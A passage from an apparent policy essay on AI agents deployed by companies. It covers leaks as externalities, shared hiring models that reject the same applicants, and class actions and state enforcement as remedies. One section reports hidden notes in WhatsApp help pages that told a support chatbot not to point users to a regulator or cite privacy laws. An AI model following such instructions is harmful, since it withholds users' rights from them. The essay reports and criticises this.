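| Who suffers the outside harm | Each company's loss if all ten are careless | Each company's cost if all ten take care | Would the companies want a rule that requires care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and guarantors | 20 | 60 | No |
| The other nine companies | 100 | 60 | Yes |

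In both cases, the waste is 400 and a company acting alone gains 40 by skipping the safeguard. But only the second case gives the companies a reason to support a rule that binds them all. A government that mistakes the first case for the second may expect cooperation from an industry that has good reason to resist.

A public good differs from both because using it doesn't wear it out. If the letting company publishes a test for namesake errors, 1,000 landlords can run it without making it less useful to anyone else. Bracha makes the general point in *Give Us Back Our Tragedy* that such resources, including information, aren't subject to the tragedy of the commons. But nobody may write the test, because the company that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.

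A company's safety can also depend on how careful other companies are, which economists call interdependent security. Suppose the letting company and a repairs firm allow their agents to read each other's records, so an intruder who gets into one system gets into both. A company without a safeguard has a 40% chance of a break-in through its own system. Each company loses 250 in any year with at least one break-in. The safeguard costs 70 but doesn't stop an intruder who comes in through the other company.

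If the repairs firm is careful, the safeguard saves the letting company 40% of 250, which is 100, so it's worth the price of 70. If the repairs firm is careless, the safeguard only cuts the risk from 64% to 40%. That saves 60, so the letting company doesn't buy it. Both companies may therefore be careful and pay 70 each, or both may be careless and face an expected loss of 160 each.

Careless deployment differs from Hardin's tragedy of the commons, in which each herdsman gains by adding a cow whatever the others do. Here each company wants to be careful as long as it can rely on the other, so an enforceable promise in their contract may be enough to keep both careful.

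### Which problem is a leak?

Most leaks from customer-facing agents are one-way externalities. For example, a letting company decides how its agent searches records, but tenants and guarantors suffer when the agent opens the wrong file.

Scholars disagree about who counts as an outsider. *Data pollution and the problem with individual privacy* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a workshop at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, where Ben-Shahar took the narrow view. He counted only harm to bystanders or the public, as when the fitness app Strava revealed secret military bases by publishing soldiers' running routes. In his view, a customer who pays a higher price because of her data has merely made a bad deal. The economist Alessandro Acquisti counted more effects as externalities, including price discrimination and the loss of privacy that one person's decision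 to share data can cause another.

On Ben-Shahar's view, the guarantor suffers an externality when the agent reveals his debts, but Sarah may not, because she chose her landlord. That distinction would be reasonable if tenants could compare landlords' software and demand a lower rent for worse security, but they can't see how an agent searches, and few would turn down a good flat because of the landlord's software. Sarah's position is therefore much closer to her guarantor's than to that of someone who accepted a risk in return for lower rent.

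The pollution comparison also fits these leaks less well than the leaks Ben-Shahar had in mind. When an agent gives Sarah's address to her former partner, it harms one person, and the company's log may show exactly what happened. His doubts about private lawsuits apply better to mass data thefts like the one at the credit agency Equifax, which affected 143 million people.

Hirsch's argument holds only if one company's leak drives customers away from other companies. A tenant who had read about the hijacked Instagram accounts might, for example, refuse to tell her landlord's agent about her income. But Ben-Shahar points out that people who say they worry about their data keep handing it over. And a tenant alarmed by Meta's carelessness can't easily stop dealing with her landlord. Trust may still collapse later, just as a fishery can look healthy until shortly before the fish run out, but that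 possibility makes the argument hard to test.

The secrecy of identifying facts is probably a better example of a resource that companies deplete. Many companies verify callers by asking for a date of birth or an old address. Each time a company leaks such facts, the check becomes less reliable for every company that uses it, including the one that leaked them. This meets all of Hsu's conditions. Each leak also makes other leaks harder to trace, so every careless company lowers p for the others.

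The theft of Drift's access tokens was an interdependent security problem. Each client could have limited what its own token gave access to, but none could secure the vendor's systems.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much control a company has. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents; in the second, several organisations agree on common rules; and in the third, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. If applicants start sending their own AI assistants to negotiate with the letting company's agent, the company will move from the first setting to the third, and its own safeguards will cover less of what can go wrong. Reid and colleagues deal mainly with agents that talk to other agents, so their work is a better guide to this future problem than to the leaks of 2025 and 2026.

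### Why an unfair refusal is different

When a landlord refuses an applicant because she is Black, one company has wronged one person, and she hasn't lost her share of a resource that everyone uses.

The safeguard model also describes this wrong poorly. It implies that a company should skip a safeguard that costs 110 and prevents 100 of harm. But a landlord can't defend itself against a claim of intentional race discrimination by showing that equal treatment would have cost it more than the applicant lost. Costs can matter more under disparate impact law, because a company can justify a rule that serves a real business purpose.

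Applicants can harm each other in one way, by sharing data about themselves. Kasy, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, imagines job seekers who disclose whether they plan to have children, under a technical guarantee that nobody can use an individual's answer against that individual. No one is therefore harmed by their own answer. But once enough people have answered, a program can be trained to predict parenthood from publicly available facts, and employers can use it to reject likely parents, including those who never answered. The job seekers would all have been better off if none had disclosed their plans. The people who share data harm one another, much as the herdsmen do, while the employer gains.

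Companies create a different shared problem when many of them use the same model. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same three lenders, and each lender refuses 30%. If the lenders decide independently, all three refuse about 27 people (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%). If they use the same model with the same cut-off, all three refuse the same 300. Each lender still refuses 30%, so a regulator that inspected them one at a time would see no change.

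*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this "outcome homogenization" and proposes that when systems share components, more people will be rejected by all of them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats shared models as bottlenecks that can close off many opportunities at once. It cites the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that such exclusion is unfair at a large scale even if the decisions are accurate overall.

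Employers can lose as well. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's theoretical result that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use an independent but less accurate method. Firms that share a method all overlook the same good applicants, whom a firm using a different method might have noticed. If each firm still does better by choosing the more accurate tool, this is close to a true tragedy of the commons, with the variety of the firms' judgments as the shared resource they use up.

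This tragedy may partly correct itself, though. An employer that screens differently can hire the good applicants everyone else has missed, whereas an angler has no such option in an empty sea. But employers don't normally find out how well rejected applicants would have done, so they may never notice the opportunity.

### Measuring repeated rejection

The best evidence from real decisions concerns pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor kept each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Of the 555 models it used, 42 served more than one employer.

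The software recommended against 42% of applications on average. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. When Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate instead of the average, the observed rates were still well above chance.

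Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that repeated rejection above that level may be distinctive to hiring through a single vendor.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Employers that made their decisions separately would probably still reject some of the same real people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicants' quality, so part of the pattern may reflect what employers reasonably want.

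When the researchers had 495 of the vendor's models score 939 applicants, each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people don't apply everywhere. In a simulation where applicants chose among positions connected to the ones they had really applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

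The data also show that a vendor's overall figures can hide discrimination. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11% of them failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

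Pymetrics didn't use language models, but *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten of them, each from a different developer. The study showed the models 760 pairs of candidates and varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age. It counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model had tossed a coin for each pair, about 1% of these candidates would have been excluded.

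The raw models, trained only to predict text, excluded 5.6% of candidates. After further training to follow instructions, the same models excluded 17.3%. They then excluded 20.1% of candidates whose graduation dates suggested they were over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones.

Most of the increase seems to have come from better judgment, because the trained models agreed more about who was qualified. Each candidate also faced the same rival in all ten models, so a plainly weaker candidate should have lost every time. The age gap is more worrying because the qualifications were identical. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after the extra training. These were fairly small open models that were given short profiles rather than full CVs, so the percentages may not apply to the products employers buy.

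Still, the study suggests that companies can't make their decisions independent just by choosing different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. If the letting company's agent wrongly turns someone away, a rival product used by another landlord may well do the same.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger of employers sharing an algorithm is exaggerated. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left out however many algorithms the employers use. Different algorithms can even leave out someone whom all of them rank second, if each employer hires a different favourite. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine. They accept that employers lose information when they all rely on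 one opinion, although combining several algorithms into one could in principle solve this.

Their argument about numbers is convincing for jobs and flats, where one person's rejection usually means that someone else is accepted. It is less convincing for loans, because a lender can approve everyone who meets its standard. A shared model can therefore increase the total number of people who get nothing, as in the example with three lenders. Even with a fixed number of flats, it matters whether the same people lose every time, because someone whom every landlord's agent rejects for five years may become homeless.

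### Can companies govern themselves?

A company that leaks its customers' records may lose those customers. The safeguard model already includes this loss in the 20 that falls on the company. Reputation alone would solve the problem if it raised that figure to 60, but customers would have to find out about the leak, blame the right company and be able to leave. Sarah may never learn that the agent opened her file, and if she does, she may still have nine months left on her lease. Reputation probably works better for a software company like Sage, whose business customers can talk to one another and switch.

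Stucke (2025) argues in *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* that competition can also make companies exploit personal data more when they profit from doing so. He cites an estimate by the UK's competition authority that publishers earned about 70% less when they couldn't sell personalised advertising but their competitors could. This pressure helps to explain why a vendor might train its models on customers' phone calls. It explains leaks less well, because a landlord earns nothing by leaking its tenants' addresses, though it may save money by not preventing leaks.

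Hardin's critics object more generally that people often manage shared resources well. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had looked after pastures and irrigation systems for centuries, work that later won her a Nobel Prize in economics. *Ostrom and the lawyers* (Rose, 2011) traces the influence of her 1990 book, *Governing the Commons*, on American legal scholars. In a later restatement published by Econlib, Hardin limited his claim to the "unmanaged" commons, which he wrote ends in ruin.

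Experiments support Ostrom. In a typical one, four players each receive 20 tokens and can put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so it costs the giver 0.6 but produces 1.6 for the group. Selfish players would give nothing and end with 20 each, while full cooperation would earn them 32 each. Real players usually give about half at first and less in later rounds. They give more if they can talk to each other or punish those who don't contribute. Fairfield and Engel use such results to argue that communication, framing and sanctions can help groups protect privacy without heavy government intervention.

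These results apply only weakly to companies that deploy agents. In the laboratory and on Ostrom's pastures, the people who make the rules also suffer if the rules fail, and they can usually see who is cheating. If ten landlords met to discuss security and all agreed to do nothing, each would be 40 better off, but the tenants who would be harmed wouldn't be at the meeting. A contributor to Boston Review who defends local management of commons concedes that federal regulation is often indispensable.

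Self-government is more likely to work where companies do harm each other. The clients of a vendor like Salesloft share an interest in checking its security, and one audit could serve all of them. Companies could also share reports of how their agents failed, since each would learn more from the others than it revealed.

### Who is to blame, and how much should they pay?

Calling careless deployment a tragedy of the commons can obscure who did wrong. A herdsman who adds one cow does nothing very bad, because it takes everyone's cows together to ruin the pasture. But a company that tells its agent to refuse everyone with a housing voucher, or gives it a login that opens every tenant's file, has made an identifiable choice, and its victims can make a claim without a theory of shared resources.

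The economic argument helps explain why so many companies make the same choice and why one lawsuit may not change how the others behave, but it isn't a good excuse for any of them. Courts generally treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it, because a whole industry can be careless.

Companies also object that heavy liability would deter useful services. Suppose that, even with every sensible safeguard, the letting company's agent causes 40 of harm a year, while earning the company 30 and saving tenants waiting time worth 50. The agent does more good than harm, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose 10 a year and switch it off, unless it could charge tenants for part of the benefit. Ben-Shahar raises a similar concern about strict limits on data collection, which reduce the benefits to the public along with the harms. He is more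 favourable to liability equal to the social cost of a spill.

Without liability, the company would make the opposite mistake and keep an agent that earned it 30 and caused others 100 of harm. The objection is therefore mainly about the amount of liability. In the safeguard example, if the company always had to pay three times the harm to others, carelessness would cost it 20 + 240 = 260, and it might spend 250 to prevent a loss of 100. The same multiple would be too low if companies paid for only one leak in four. A court would then have to award four times the harm to others, or 320, in each successful case for the company to expect to pay the full 80. This is hard on the company that gets caught, and the multiple should fall as more victims recover their losses.

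## Claims brought by groups of victims

Careless companies pay for few of their leaks, partly because most victims never claim compensation. Someone who lost $50 won't spend $500 to recover it. If 20,000 tenants lost $50 each, the letting company has done $1 million of damage and may pay for none of it.

### Why victims don't sue alone

Small claims courts make suing cheaper, but it still isn't easy. Jake Moffatt won C$812 from Air Canada without a lawyer, after months of emails. Sarah Evans would have to keep renting from the company while suing it, and she might need an expert to read the agent's logs. If the expert charges $30,000, it makes no sense for one tenant to pay that alone, but 20,000 tenants sharing the fee would pay $1.50 each.

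Other victims don't know that they can complain, and may first ask the company's own chatbot. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes text hidden from users in the help pages of Meta's WhatsApp. One note, about people who couldn't delete their account because they had lost their phone or number, told an AI system not to recommend that they contact a regulator. Another told it not to cite privacy laws once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user had brought those laws up. The Hacker News points out in *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) that WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to a regulator.

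WhatsApp told WIRED that these notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had put them on the pages, and that it didn't want its chatbots to give legal advice. Saltman's company sells data-deletion software, so it benefits from the story, but it also reported that most of the 102 notes it found were harmless. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the chatbot followed the instructions.

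A company has good reason to stop a chatbot from interpreting the law, because the chatbot may get it wrong. But telling a user that a regulator exists isn't legal advice. The second note did send people with legal questions to a lawyer, though that is little help with a €100 claim.

### How an American class action works

In a class action, a few people sue for everyone in the same position, and the others are included unless they opt out. A judge must first certify the class. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, sets out the conditions in federal court. The class must be too large for everyone to sue by name, its members must share questions of law or fact, and the people who sue must have claims typical of the class and protect the others' interests. If the class wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class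 action must be better than the alternatives.

If a thief copied all 20,000 tenants' files, the main shared question would be whether the letting company's security was reasonable, which a court could answer once for everyone. How much each tenant lost is an individual question, and the company would argue that the individual questions outweigh the shared ones.

After certification, class members receive a notice and can exclude themselves. Most cases settle before certification, so the judge often considers the class and the settlement together. In the case over the 2017 theft of card data from more than 300 Sonic Drive-In restaurants, Judge Gwin certified the class, approved the settlement and awarded the lawyers' fees in a single order. When a judge reviews a settlement, both sides want it approved, so the judge gets little help finding its faults. In the FTC's sample, only 0.0003% of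 the people notified objected.

The lawyers usually get nothing if they lose. If they win, judges commonly give them a quarter to a third of the money.

A settlement binds everyone who stays in the class. That suits a tenant who lost $50, but it could badly hurt Sarah, whose former partner now has her address, because accepting $50 might end her claim for the cost of moving. She should opt out, but hardly anyone does. The FTC found an opt-out rate of 0.01%, which would be two of the 20,000 tenants.

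### Whether automation makes claims easier to group

In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who accused Walmart of paying and promoting them less than men. Local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, and the court found nothing that tied those decisions together. Had Walmart used one program everywhere, the women could have challenged the program, which is the best reason to expect AI to make group claims easier.

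A group claim works well against a written rule. When the letting company's agent turns away 360 applicants because one line of its instructions counts only wages as income, a court can decide once whether the company can justify that rule. Victims of a leak also have the same complaint if it came from a search with no account restriction or a transcript database with no password.

Claims about an agent's conversations are harder to group than claims about a web page, because the agent may tell each customer something different. If it reveals too much 40 times a month, one disclosure may concern a man's debts and another a woman's illness, and a judge could decide that the cases have too little in common. But if the agent replaced clerks, it probably made claims easier to group in one respect. The clerks' telephone calls varied just as much and left fewer records. With the agent's transcripts,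 software could search a million conversations for details about people other than the customer and list the victims.

A vendor can also complicate a group claim by arguing that each client used its product differently. Judge Lin found that applicants had enough in common for others to join Mobley's age discrimination claim against Workday, but she applied the lenient test used early in a case.

Sometimes a court can tell that a group was harmed but not which of its members were. In the earlier example, the agent rejected 280 Black applicants, 80 of whom would have passed at the white applicants' rate. If those 80 lost $5,000 each, the company could pay $400,000 and each of the 280 could receive about $1,430. The company would pay for the harm it did, but 200 people would receive money they aren't owed and the other 80 would recover less than a third of their loss. Some American courts have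 divided back pay roughly this way. In the Walmart case, however, the Supreme Court rejected a plan to extrapolate from sample cases, calling it "Trial by Formula".

Legislators can avoid the problem by banning the use of a tool regardless of its result. A job applicant argued that the pharmacy chain CVS's AI-scored video interview was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to require. On that theory, everyone who took the interview had the same claim, whether or not they got the job.

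Under *TransUnion*, every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court. Claims that depend less on what happened to each person are easier to group, but they also make it harder to show that each person was injured. Claims over secretly recorded calls may still meet the requirement because courts already treat eavesdropping as an injury, but a tenant whose file merely sat in an unprotected database probably can't meet it.

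### Arbitration clauses

Even a group of customers that meets every requirement for a class action may never reach a judge, because many American companies' terms send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing, and forbid customers to bring claims as a group. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T after it charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce bans on class claims in many consumer contracts, but in the Concepcions' case the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule.

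The letting company could put the same clause in its lease or next to its agent's chat window. A court would ask whether the customer had fair notice of the clause and agreed to it, so putting it in the lease is safer for the company than putting it in small print by the chat window. Sarah's guarantor may have agreed to neither the lease nor the chat terms, in which case he could join a class action that Sarah can't, even though the same agent exposed both their records.

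Companies defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than court. An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, argues that low claims rates in class settlements undermine the view that class actions serve consumers better. It cites a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, which found an average claims rate of 4% when larger cases were given more weight. Low claims rates are a fair criticism of class settlements but a weak argument for arbitration, because very few consumers arbitrate. The same study counted roughly 600 arbitration cases a year across six large financial markets, while class settlements paid millions of people. The CFPB banned class waivers in many financial contracts in 2017, and Congress repealed the ban within months.

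Lawyers can use arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them by filing thousands of individual cases at once, since the company often has to pay a fee for each. In 2020, a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before anyone had heard a case. Many companies have since rewritten their terms to make this harder.

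European consumers have more protection. In the UK, for example, a clause that forces a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is automatically unfair.

### What class members receive

FTC staff studied 149 consumer settlements, not all of them about data. The median claims rate was 9%, and the rate depended heavily on how lawyers contacted people. The last row below comes from the FTC's own refunds, which it posts as cheques to known customers without requiring a claim.

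| How the company contacts people | Share who respond | Out of 20,000 tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Email, with a claim to file | 3% | 600 |
| Postcard, with a claim to file | 6% | 1,200 |
| Letter with a claim form | 10% | 2,000 |
| Cheque in the post | 67% | 13,400 |

Larger payments didn't seem to persuade more people to claim. Many may not have understood the notice. When the FTC showed people sample emails, fewer than half realised the emails were about a settlement or a refund. In the CFPB's study, claims rates were nearly 90% lower where people had to supply documents, but the FTC found no clear relationship between document requirements and claims rates in its sample.

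The consumer group Public Citizen concludes that settlements should pay people directly whenever possible. The letting company should do so, since it could credit each tenant's rent account.

Estimates of what each victim gets seem to contradict one another. In *Post-Spokeo, Data Breach Defendants Can't Get Spooked*, written for the insurer Beazley, Antonucci, Horn and colleagues found that companies paid $0.73 to $5.23 per class member for exposing personal data and $2.50 to $13.63 for health data. Half of the FTC's settlements offered typical payments of $69 or more. A study summarised by the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy found an average of about $2,500 per plaintiff.

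The first two figures can both be right, because if 4% of class members file claims and receive $69 each, the company pays an average of $2.76 per class member. The $2,500 average comes only from the 28 cases, out of 86 the researchers asked about, in which lawyers agreed to share figures, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary class member receives. All these figures are old, but they suggest that tenants should expect tens of dollars rather than thousands if they file a claim, and nothing if they don't.

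Judges rarely decide data breach suits on the merits. TeachPrivacy reports that in one study of more than 230 suits, about half settled and plaintiffs won a ruling in only two. *Unto the (Data) Breach* (Tschider, 2025), a study of 225 cases, calls standing a nearly insurmountable obstacle. A company may still settle for a few dollars per person to avoid the small risk of a ruling that costs it hundreds per person.

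Much of the money in class settlements doesn't reach the victims. The law firm Jones Day (2020), which defends companies, found that when class members had to file claims, they received on average only 23% of the settlement amount. The rest went to fees, expenses and charities. SafeRent's rejected applicants received a larger share of their settlement, up to about half.

How much this matters depends on whether the lawsuit is meant to compensate victims or deter the company. If the letting company pays $1 million however much is claimed, it has the same reason to be careful next time whether its tenants or their lawyers get the money. If it keeps whatever nobody claims, a confusing notice saves it money and weakens the deterrent too. Judges should be much more suspicious of settlements that let the company keep unclaimed money.

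Settlements may also change what the company does. *Data Breach*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that companies typically promise better security for a set period, but that they might have made some of the improvements anyway. SafeRent's promise not to score applicants with housing vouchers is more valuable because it is specific and an outsider can check whether the company has kept it.

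### Representative actions in the EU

European law relies more on approved organisations than on victims who volunteer to lead a case. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a victim can ask a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf and, where national law allows, to claim compensation. Countries may also let such bodies sue without a victim's request, but not for compensation.

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every EU country to let approved bodies seek compensation for consumers and orders to stop illegal conduct. To get an order, the body doesn't have to sign up consumers or prove that anyone suffered a loss. A consumer group could therefore try to make the letting company restrict its agent's searches to prevent another leak.

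The Austrian privacy group noyb is one of these approved bodies. In May 2025, it threatened to sue Meta over its plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram users' data without asking for their consent. It calculated that compensating about 400 million users at €500 each would cost €200 billion. That sum is best read as a bargaining position, because Meta disputes that it broke the law, every user would have to show damage, and awards are usually far smaller. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an emergency ban, and Meta began training on schedule.

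The directive lets each country decide how people join a claim for compensation. The Netherlands and Portugal generally include their own residents unless they opt out, while Germany, France and Italy require people to opt in. Consumers who live in another country must always opt in. If only 5% of the letting company's tenants signed up under an opt-in rule, a €2 million claim would shrink to €100,000, which might not cover the legal fees. Germany reduces this problem by letting people register until three weeks after the final hearing, when they have a better idea of how the case is going.

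Opt-out claims over personal data may be legally vulnerable even in the Netherlands. In 2025, a Rotterdam court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such claims are compatible with Article 80 of the GDPR, which seems to require a request from each victim before anyone can claim compensation on their behalf.

The directive also covers only the laws it lists, which include the GDPR and the AI Act but not the EU's bans on discrimination. A consumer group could use it to challenge a landlord whose AI agent rejects people without human review, but a claim that the agent rejected them because of their race would need a separate national procedure, such as France's.

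### The UK after Lloyd v Google

The UK had left the EU before the directive applied, and its Supreme Court then blocked the most promising alternative. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google for secretly tracking more than four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He relied on an old rule that lets one person represent everyone with the same interest, without asking them. He sought the same amount for each user to avoid examining millions of people's browsing, and suggested £750, which would have cost Google about £3 billion in total.

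The court rejected this in 2021 because the law then in force required proof of damage to each person, and the tracking had affected some users far more than others. It suggested that a representative could first seek a ruling that the company had broken the law, and individuals could then claim their own losses. That makes legal sense but is hard to fund, because the first stage produces no money and the second brings back the problem of the £100 claim.

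Victims can still sue together if each of them signs up, as the 432 police officers did over their pension statements, but somebody has to find them first. The government decided in 2021 not to let charities sue on behalf of data protection victims without the victims' permission.

Parliament does allow opt-out claims in competition law. One academic is bringing such a claim against Meta on behalf of about 45 million people, arguing that it abused its market power to take users' data. The letting company's tenants couldn't bring a similar claim unless their landlord dominated its market.

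### Should new AI laws let victims sue?

A private right of action lets victims sue under a law instead of leaving enforcement to officials. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that new AI laws shouldn't include one. Goldberg and Hansen, who wrote the paper, work for a law firm that defends companies. They accept that injured people should be able to sue under existing laws, but they object to lawsuits for fixed penalties where nobody was harmed.

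The main example is Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints. In 2019, the state's highest court held that people could sue over a violation without any further injury. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The hamburger chain White Castle faced a possible $17 billion bill for scanning 9,500 workers' fingerprints without proper disclosures, because every scan counted as a new violation. A penalty of nearly $1.8 million per worker is indefensible. But the company was never likely to pay it, and in 2024 Illinois changed the law so that repeated scans of one person count only once.

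Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study in which the average plaintiff received $506 and the lawyers received $11.5 million. This compares one victim's payment with the fees of the lawyers for the whole class, so it shows very little without the size of the classes. If a class had 45,000 members, they would have received almost $23 million in total, and the lawyers' share would be about a third of the money paid to members and lawyers together. Most victims of data breaches get much less than $506.

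The paper warns that state courts are less strict than federal courts about requiring plaintiffs to show an injury. That is true of claims under Illinois's biometric law, but not of every claim in the state. In January 2025, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a patient couldn't sue over a leak that might have exposed her social security number (Maatman, Donoho and Schaller, *Illinois Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of Data Breach Class Action*).

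Their better argument is that officials can use judgment. They can investigate before they accuse anyone, and can let an honest company fix its mistake. California's attorney general said in 2021 that 75% of companies that received a warning under the state's privacy law had fixed the problem. This works well when a website is missing a notice, but it doesn't help Sarah, because her former partner already knows her address and the company can't undo that.

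At one point Goldberg and Hansen go much further, arguing that the use of AI shouldn't lead to penalties or other relief unless someone used it maliciously and caused specific harm. Under that test, almost none of the companies described so far would face penalties or other relief. Meta's recovery tool, for example, gave away thousands of accounts because of a missing check rather than malice.

Supporters of private lawsuits, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reply that officials can't pursue every violation. AI agents make enforcement harder because thousands of small landlords and employers can each deploy one, and no regulator can watch them all. Officials also change their minds about which laws to enforce. When the federal government stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, Mobley could continue his only because the law allowed him to sue for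 himself.

Instead of following Illinois's original rule, a law could offer one fixed payment per person, only to people whose sensitive data reached an outsider or whom an agent refused under an illegal rule. California's data breach law already comes close to this for leaked data. The proposed law would remove most of the absurd cases while leaving tenants a claim that a lawyer might take.

### Groups that test and sue

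A charity that tests companies' AI agents can bring a claim without a class or thousands of victims. For example, Open Communities and one renter got Harbor Group and PERQ to change how they treated voucher holders.

American law has supported this kind of case since 1982, when the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a housing company that had falsely told her it had no flats. She didn't intend to rent one, but the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information. The court also let a charity sue because the discrimination had interfered with its work helping people find homes. But in 2024, in a case about abortion pills, the court ruled that an organisation can't gain standing to sue merely by spending money to oppose something. A charity that only runs tests therefore has a weaker claim to standing than one that also helps renters and finds that an AI agent is giving them false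 answers.

Testing for violations can become a business. Goldberg and Hansen describe a woman who filed more than 600 lawsuits against hotels whose websites lacked information about disabled access, though she didn't plan to stay at them. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether she could sue, but she dropped her cases before it ruled. Such campaigns would cost even less to run against AI agents. Courts can limit the abuse by considering what the test found, since missing information on a website may have hurt nobody. A clear racial gap in who gets to view a home, however, is evidence that real applicants are losing homes.

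Charities can't replace class actions, because they usually recover their own costs rather than the victims' losses. They also need money to sue, and in early 2025 the federal housing department cancelled grants to dozens of fair housing groups. But one charity's tests can give class action lawyers evidence that an agent treated many people in the same illegal way, which they often lack at the start.

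## Enforcement by states, and insurance or funds to pay victims

The attorney general of each US state, its chief law officer, can sue companies in the public's name without needing thousands of victims to fill in claim forms. Attorneys general can also do several things that victims and charities can't.

### What a state can do that victims can't

Victims usually get a company's documents only after they've sued and a judge has let the case continue. Most attorneys general can send a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to produce documents or answer questions before anyone has filed a lawsuit. The Texas attorney general sent such demands to Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 to find out whether their chatbots had misled people about privacy, among other things (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A state that investigated the letting company could ask for its AI agent's instructions,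 its search code and the results for every applicant. Mobley is still trying to get that kind of data about Workday.

A state also doesn't usually have to prove that anyone lost money. *TransUnion* limits who can sue in federal court, but attorneys general can enforce consumer protection laws in their own states' courts, often without showing an injury. California settled with Glow, the maker of a fertility app, over risks the app posed to users' information, although no breach had occurred. Frazier (2025), in *Data Defenders*, counts this among the states' successes. A state could take the same approach to an agent whose login opens every tenant's file, before the agent opens one it shouldn't.

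If the state wins, the court can order the company to change its practices, return money and pay a penalty for each violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, though judges can award much less. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the letting company's agent makes 40 improper disclosures a month, the maximum penalty for a year would be $1.2 million at California's rate. If the court instead counted each of the 20,000 exposed files, the maximum would be $50 million.

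Arbitration clauses don't bind a state that never agreed to them. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a federal agency could sue the restaurant chain Waffle House for compensation on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. A California appeal court applied the same reasoning in 2023, when Uber and Lyft tried to use their drivers' arbitration agreements against the state. If a tenant's lease requires arbitration, a state lawsuit may therefore be the only way to bring a claim about the landlord's AI agent before a judge.

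### A lender, a landlord and several chatbots

Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to decide who could borrow and on what terms, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in July 2025, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that one model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleged that Earnest had a rule that automatically refused people because of their immigration status, and that it sent rejected applicants inaccurate explanations. Earnest agreed to stop using the default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI, and report regularly to the attorney general.

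In the settlement described in National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, the state relied on its consumer protection law and a federal law on equal access to credit, neither of which was written for AI.

The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. If courts in later cases find that failing to test is itself an unfair practice, a company couldn't lower its legal risk by never looking for bias. But Earnest settled, so no court has accepted the argument.

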